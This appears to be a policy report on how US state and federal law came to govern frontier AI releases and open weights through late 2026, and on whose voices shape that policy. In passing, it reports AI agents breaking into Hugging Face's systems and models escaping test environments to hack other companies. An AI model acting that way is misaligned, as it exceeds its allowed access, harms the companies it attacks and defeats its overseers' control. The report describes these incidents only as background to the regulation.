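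The amendments did not win over most critics. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla asked the governor to consider the serious harm the bill might still do to open-source AI. The Legislature passed the bill by a wide margin at the end of August.

### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of their risks. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, he wrote, so a law that covered only the largest ones "could give the public a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one was using it in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

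Newsom's veto message did not mention open-source developers or liability for modified models. Its main argument could have hurt those developers, because a law aimed at dangerous small models would affect many more of the people who publish weights. Newsom did stress that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the technology industry had lobbied intensely against the bill. The wider opposition probably made the veto easier. Open-source groups gave that opposition a public-interest argument that large companies could not have made as convincingly, but nothing in Newsom's reasons shows that these groups changed his mind.

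### From the expert report to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would help California develop workable rules. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, the group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li had opposed the bill because of its likely effect on open models and academic research.

The experts published a draft report in March 2025, accepted public comments into April and released the final version in June. They recommended more transparency, protection for employees who report dangers, a system for reporting incidents, and independent assessment of risks. In the final version, they warned that evidence of some serious risks had grown since the draft. New models had come out in the meantime, so the public comments may not have prompted that warning.

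Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025, which at first covered whistleblower protection and a plan for public computing. In July he added duties for AI companies, based on the experts' recommendations. The final text (GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) cites their report. This is good evidence that the report influenced the law, but much weaker evidence that the public's comments did.

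| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations |
| Companies with the most duties | Any developer of a covered model | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability, safety plan | No separate duty |
| At release | Tests and safeguards | A published report, with risk assessments from large companies |
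| Unreasonably dangerous release | Forbidden | No direct ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

A company covered by SB 53 can publish the weights of a risky model as long as it makes the required disclosures and follows its own safety framework. Large developers must explain how they review risks before deciding to release a model, and they can be fined for violating their framework. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company can still write a lenient framework, but outsiders can now read it and compare it with what the company does.

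SB 53 also removed the main worry about modified models. It counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations. Almost nobody who adapts a published model uses close to that many. The law also doesn't forbid the original developer from releasing a model just because somebody might later make it dangerous.

Safety groups also lost a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records the requirement in an earlier version of the bill, but the Legislature removed it even though the expert report had supported outside assessment. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

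The safety groups' failed bill probably still helped SB 53 pass, because it led Newsom to appoint the experts and made SB 53 look moderate by comparison. Companies also had less to object to, since several of the largest already published safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. But the groups had wanted a law that could stop a dangerous release, and SB 53 mainly requires companies to describe how they decide whether to release a model.

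### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

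Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised, and she signed it in December. In New York a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later amend it, and the amendments followed in March 2026.

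Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The amended law dropped the ban on dangerous releases and cut the two maximum fines, from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. It no longer covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, which helps developers who publish them. But Bores kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The law also set up an office that can write further rules on reporting and publication, and large developers must register with it before operating a frontier model in the state.

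Cooley also lists outside audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions that Hochul's amendments removed, but MultiState reports that legislators took out both before passing the bill. MultiState is more likely to be right about whistleblowers, because the passed bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no section heading on protecting employees. If so, the governor was responsible for the loss of the release ban, but not for every provision that safety groups lost.

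### The law in late 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

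California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's amended law will follow on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides them before then. Neither law bans releasing open-weight models. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Safety groups had failed to get that requirement into the California and New York laws.

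Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech (who wrote the Illinois law) also asked AI companies in 2026 to agree among themselves to slow the development of more powerful models, with independent checks. They made the request after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Their laws can penalise a company for hiding a risk or breaking its published rules, but do not limit how fast the industry develops models, so the three had to rely on persuasion.

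People who want to change the state laws can try to influence two agencies. California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must take account of input from academics, companies and the open-source community. A lower threshold would cover more developers and a higher one fewer, but the Legislature would have to pass a bill to make either change. In New York, the new office can add reporting rules without a new law, and both sides could comment on the text of a proposed rule.

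## What has advocacy changed in US federal policy?

Congress has passed no law on how companies release frontier models. Advocates' clearest federal success came in July 2025, when the Senate refused to penalise states for regulating AI. California and New York then passed laws for frontier developers. Members of Congress have since written strong bills of their own, and publishing model weights is still legal. It is less clear how much campaigners contributed to the Senate's refusal or to keeping the publication of weights legal.

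### The 2025 attempt to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban was a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Google and OpenAI were among the companies that wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They argued that differing state rules would hold back innovation.

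Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the Senate effort to ban state AI regulation. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee responded by making the ban a condition for broadband funding. According to Insurance Journal, a state that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure under the Senate version. Shared equally, that is $10 million a state, which California could easily have done without.

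Opponents of the ban included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Privacy and technology groups, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also campaigned against it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared that the ban would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protected children or country musicians from harmful AI tools. Critics said the weaker version would still restrict states while Congress had passed no broad AI law, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. On 30 June Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing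 to delete the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

Senators felt less strongly than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision, because defending it would have gained him little once the compromise had failed. The real contest was over a few Republican votes in the days before.

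#### What did the public add?

State officials might have defeated the ban on their own. They were defending powers they already used, and the governors gave Republican senators a respectable reason to oppose part of their own party's bill. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* mentions weeks of criticism from governors and officials of both parties.

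Public campaigners probably mattered most after Blackburn made her deal with Cruz. The deal's exemptions were meant to satisfy people worried about children and musicians, but critics argued they did not go far enough. Blackburn explained her change of mind by saying she had long worked with parents as well as state legislators, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told News From The States that the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators in both parties. But Givens leads an advocacy group, and Blackburn also had Tennessee's own laws to protect, so nobody can separate the public's contribution from the officials'.

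The argument over the moratorium had little to do with frontier models. Cantwell's examples of what states should be able to do were fighting robocalls and deepfakes and regulating self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Groups worried about dangerous releases therefore benefited from a coalition that had mostly formed to protect other laws. California passed SB 53 less than three months later.

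### Later attempts at pre-emption

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | Loss of federal money for states that regulated AI; the Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Federal agencies to act against state laws |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Pre-emption for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | Pre-emption of new state laws on some frontier-model duties |
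| September 2026 | Senate draft | Pre-emption alongside new federal duties |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws stay in force |

An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. EPIC has contested every federal move towards pre-empting state AI laws since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The dispute has also reached the courts, where Colorado's AI law is the test case.

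The June 2026 draft was harder for safety groups to judge because it included much that they wanted. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte (a California Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Massachusetts Democrat), proposed that large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, but also proposed overriding state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and made the same objection.

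Roll Call reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation".

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, which links the change to criticism of the draft. Consumer and child-safety groups gained a great deal, because the bill would not have affected most state laws on how people use AI. Groups concerned with frontier models gained much less, because California, New York and Illinois had been legislating on the subjects it did cover.

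*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. Two days later, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026).

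By December none of the three main frontier bills pre-empted stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Campaigners probably deserve some of the credit, since they objected to one provision that its sponsors then narrowed and Trahan later dropped. But Trahan also no longer had to agree the text with a Republican, because Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act. The White House had also become concerned about frontier AI, a change Bullock traces to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

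### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

Supporters of open models worried instead that security concerns would lead Washington to restrict the publication of weights. On 24 July 2026, a group of 25 companies and organisations published a letter opposing such restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the first signatories. The non-profits Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed.

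The letter did not name any bill, but members of Congress had introduced two relevant ones the day before. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend the deployment of a dangerous frontier model. The other bill, from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two representatives, would help AI companies share information about distillation by foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). Neither bill was a general ban on open weights. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to punish unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general.

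They made the usual arguments about wider access, price competition and customers' control of their own data. They also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and tools.

#### The risk that the signatories admitted

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. Hugging Face's use of an open model to defend itself supports this. But publishing the weights also gives attackers the model, and a company can instead give defenders access through a vetted programme.

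They also compared open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect for faults. The comparison works for finding faults but less well for fixing them. Careful users are safer once they install repaired software, but an attacker can keep using a model's old weights after the developer repairs it.

#### From 25 signatories to 273

The text of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) barely changed as the list of signatories grew. The 273 names include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. EleutherAI also signed, as did the developers of Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on one's own computer.

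OpenAI signed even though it keeps its best models closed. Signing committed it only to opposing restrictions, not to publishing any models, and it had its own open gpt-oss models to protect. Most of the other signatories are businesses, and many of them develop, host or buy open models. The longer list is therefore good evidence that the technology industry wanted open weights to stay legal, but weak evidence of what the public wanted.

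#### The case for restrictions

People who favour restrictions can begin their argument with the risk that the letter's signatories admitted. The letter proposed protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but NTIA had acknowledged in 2024 that proof of danger may come only after a model's weights are public.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese AI models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

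These measures would restrict the use of models rather than their release. Congress cannot stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing weights, but it can prohibit federal contractors from running them. The chairs also recommended building up American open models, which the July signatories supported too. DoorDash, one of the companies the chairs cited as examples, had signed the longer version of the letter.

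#### What the government has done since

Congress has not restricted open weights, and Meta published Muse Spark Open in October. But the administration has tightened its control over frontier releases in general. By August it required advance notice, and Hashim and colleagues say its current approach amounts to approval before release. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

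The July letter may have discouraged restrictions aimed only at open models, but the administration had already committed to supporting open models a year earlier, in its AI Action Plan. If officials had no serious plan to abandon that policy, the letter changed very little.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government would also have to prove its case in court,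 and the bill would override some state laws.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

#### What safety advocates objected to

Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. In June, the Commerce Department had needed only hours to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Hashim also feared that passing a weak law would leave Congress unwilling to pass a stronger one.

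The limits of 50 people and $1 billion came from a California law, SB 53, as Politico noted. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that companies must assess and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to determine when the government could stop a release. Suppose tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but officials know of nobody who plans to try. Lawyers could argue for weeks over whether the risk was imminent. If the developer published the weights in the meantime, the government would have no way to get them back even if it won the case.

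Anthropic had a reasonable argument for some of this. After the June order, it had called for a transparent process based on technical facts. A court hearing would also protect any developer, including one that publishes weights, from an arbitrary order. But Congress could require court approval and still set a lower threshold of danger.

#### What Anthropic agreed to change

Within four days of the draft bill's publication, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic did not promise to change the high bar for blocking a model. Its spokesperson had told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June.

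Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them in that form. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Dario Amodei's ideas about slowing AI development were too new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Cimino had addressed particular complaints but not the main one. He argued that a company shows legislators what it would settle for when it circulates a bill, and that Anthropic was willing to settle for too little.

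On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He admitted mistakes in the process.

The promise to rewrite the passage on state laws was almost certainly a response to the criticism, since it came quickly and closely matched one of the complaints. But safety advocates could object only because someone had given Politico the confidential draft, which until then had been available to a few congressional offices but not to its likely opponents.

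### How the three federal bills would control release

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills in more detail.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
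| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Meeting the government's safety standards |
| Limits on the speed of development | No | No | The regulator could require them |

If the government did not respond, a developer would have to keep waiting under the MONITOR Act but could presumably go ahead under the FRONTIER Act. This difference matters most for open weights, because officials who acted too late could not recall them. But a slow licensing office could hold up harmless models for months, and a university waiting to study one would have no way to speed up the decision.

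The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier than either. Government evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff used it and before outside release. The regulator could also require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in meaningful control of development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

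The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Open-source developers had feared a similar rule in California's SB 1047. The burden on them would depend on whether the rule covered copies of their models that others had modified.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and counted later "substantial modification" towards that total, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Someone who heavily modified a very large open model might therefore have become a frontier developer, though the stricter duties depended on how much a company spent on AI.

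#### Which provisions did advocates ask for?

In their September letter, the 20 organisations made three main requests: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and outside use, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice from experts and safety leaders. The FRONTIER Act would meet the requests on evaluation and state laws but not the one on binding standards.

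The match is close enough to suggest that the sponsors had listened to safety groups. But they also gave another reason. Jacobs pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, incidents that the September letter had used as its main evidence. Campaigners may have supplied much of the bills' design, and the incidents may have persuaded legislators that they needed a bill.

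Supporters of independent verification can make a similar claim about the FRONTIER Act. Andrew Freedman of Fathom praised the July version for relying on verifiers who compete for work and are accountable for results, according to Capitol Releases. One of the bill's cosponsors credited researchers and civil society advocates with contributing to it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

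In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. He said that experts and industry executives were both warning of serious danger, and he was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

AI companies' own staff have received the clearest credit for their advocacy. A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government track how far AI systems can develop their successors. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides says the bill "responds directly" to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, so this is weak evidence that a letter from ordinary citizens would have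 had the same effect. The bill would only monitor self-improvement, while the employees had asked for help developing ways to slow it down.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They will then choose which bills reach a committee or a vote, and can summon company executives to hearings. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

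According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes in the election outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly, which may make legislators less afraid of the industry's spending. Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely now, but votes cast for Democrats because of prices or healthcare do not show support for licensing AI models.

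President Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He may be more willing to sign a bill than he was in 2025, since his administration already controls some releases without a new law. But he could also loosen those controls without Congress.

Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Their sponsors will have to introduce them again, which gives open-source developers and safety groups another chance to argue over the text. Even if the bills then pass, delay will be a problem. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed it in March 2027, government evaluators might not begin routine testing until September 2028.

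## Whose voices are heard, and can participation be bought or faked?

The people who petition AI companies, comment to agencies or meet legislators are a small and unusual part of the public. Companies and rich donors can pay for attention that most people never get, and some campaigns have invented supporters. Officials therefore can't just count messages to find out what the public thinks about releasing AI models.

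### How participants differ from the public

People decide for themselves whether to join a consultation or protest, so those who do usually have strong opinions, spare time or something at stake. The anonymous individuals who answered NTIA's 2024 consultation strongly favoured open models, and ten accounts wrote 28% of the #Keep4o posts that Lai studied. A representative poll uses a sample that resembles the whole population, including people who would never write to an agency.

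Polls of American adults show wide support for caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 58% of adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

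*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters named other issues, such as the cost of living and government corruption. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

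None of these questions asked who should be able to download a model. Someone who wants slower development might still want companies to publish weights, so that a few firms don't control the technology. Answers would probably also vary greatly with the wording. A pollster could describe the same policy as letting companies publish powerful models that criminals can modify, or as letting researchers run AI without depending on a large company. Polls are therefore a better guide to how cautious people want the government to be than to what a rule on open weights should contain.

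### When should some voices count for more?

A poll gives everyone's opinion equal weight, which suits the question of how much risk a society should accept in return for cheaper or more widely available AI, because everyone shares the risk. Polls are a poor way to find out whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. A virologist who has tested the model knows more about that than a thousand randomly chosen adults, and other virologists can check the answer.

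Experts can also have opinions on matters beyond their expertise. Pew surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and found that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts understand the technology better, but many of them earn their living from it, and the forecast also depends on jobs and politics. The two groups hardly differed on regulation. 56% of the experts worried more about too little regulation than too much, so deferring to them would not necessarily lead to lighter rules.

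People directly affected by a decision have a different claim to be heard. A clinic that cannot send patients' recordings to an outside server knows about a problem that officials may have overlooked, and has to live with it. But some affected people are much easier to find than others. A subscriber who loses a favourite model notices at once. The future victims of a cyberattack do not know who they are, and neither do the patients who might benefit from a treatment developed with an open model.

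The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Officials who hear only from organised groups will tend to underrate harms and benefits that are spread thinly across the public. They can partly correct this by asking who would unknowingly gain or lose from a decision, and by looking for evidence about those people.

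### Who supplies the evidence?

Regulators might come to depend on AI companies for information even if they read every comment. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when well-resourced groups submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 federal AI consultations by counting the sources that commenters cited.

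The researchers analysed 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, or 19%. They left out 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, along with files without readable text, supplementary documents and near-identical comments. Individuals had sent 8,327 of the short comments, which is 61% of everything the agencies received. Most of the other short comments were form comments of about a paragraph.

The results therefore describe only commenters who wrote at length. Businesses were the largest remaining group, with 709 comments. An official who skipped short comments to save time would miss what most members of the public sent.

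| Who commented | All citations, relative to a business comment of the same length | Citations of research articles, on the same basis |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

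Businesses mostly cited websites. They cited much less technical literature than other commenters, the opposite of what would be expected if they were overwhelming agencies with it. Tran and colleagues therefore doubt that comments alone give industry control over what regulators know. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of the self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society groups. The researchers suggest that any risk of capture through comments comes from a few organisations of various kinds.

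But citations are only a rough measure of information. A company can describe its unpublished test results or its costs without citing anything, and the websites in the count may include companies' own technical reports. Businesses may also leave the formal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses.

#### Business influence on final rules

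Research on rules outside AI gives more reason for concern. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence, but later work with more data found that it did. One of the later studies, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), covered almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules. It found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted.

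Businesses may be persuasive because of the subjects they raise rather than their citations. Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of industry comments focused mainly on economic costs and benefits, which agencies must assess for major rules. Law firms concentrated on legal objections, which agencies have to answer. Individuals spread their comments over many subjects, including the environment, health and fairness, so officials had more trouble finding a common point to address.

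Spangher and colleagues treat this as evidence for Wagner's theory, while Tran and colleagues found little support for it. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A company may influence a rule by explaining what it would cost, even if a university supplies most of the research.

### Does contacting a legislator work?

Legislators who hear from many constituents may already be inclined to agree with them, so it is hard to tell whether the messages changed anything. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators receive the messages.

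Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) describes an experiment conducted during a real campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. Supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, and legislators in that group were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than the others. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar experiment in Michigan, where constituents contacted randomly chosen legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and found an effect of about 12 percentage points.

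These are large effects for such a cheap method, but conditions in New Hampshire were unusually favourable. Each member of its lower house represents only about 3,300 people, so a few emails can stand out. Neither bill much resembled a dispute between some of the world's richest companies. The results are most relevant to AI bills in state legislatures, especially when a specific vote is close. They are a weaker guide to Congress, whose members get far more messages, and almost no guide to agencies or companies.

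#### Constituents and donors

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied access instead of votes in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its local members and the member of Congress. Everyone who hoped to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this to only a randomly chosen third of the offices. It told the rest only that they were local constituents.

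Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew the visitors were donors. Meetings with the member of Congress or the chief of staff were rarer, taking place with 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations and 2.4% of the others. There were only about 11 such meetings in all, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

This experiment applies more easily to AI policy because it took place in Congress and did not depend on the subject of the bill. A volunteer open-source maintainer and a researcher worried about dangerous models would presumably both find it harder to get a meeting than a donor would. But the experiment measured only donors' access and did not test whether legislators changed their positions after meeting them. It also did not involve professional lobbyists, who may get meetings because an office already knows them and finds their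 information useful.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $1.2 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million and Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million, according to a Financial Times report summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the same period, much as in earlier years. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone had overtaken Nvidia by the second quarter.

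Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter as politicians of both parties criticised the industry, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, which for Meta includes social media, so they overstate spending on AI. They also don't show what officials did in response. But the money pays for people who can draft a bill and take it to congressional offices, as Anthropic's staff did in 2026, and few volunteer groups can afford that.

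#### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Election spending was far larger. Most of it went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks led the fight over AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

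The contest was therefore partly among AI companies and their investors, and neither network can claim to speak only for the public. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go to elections.

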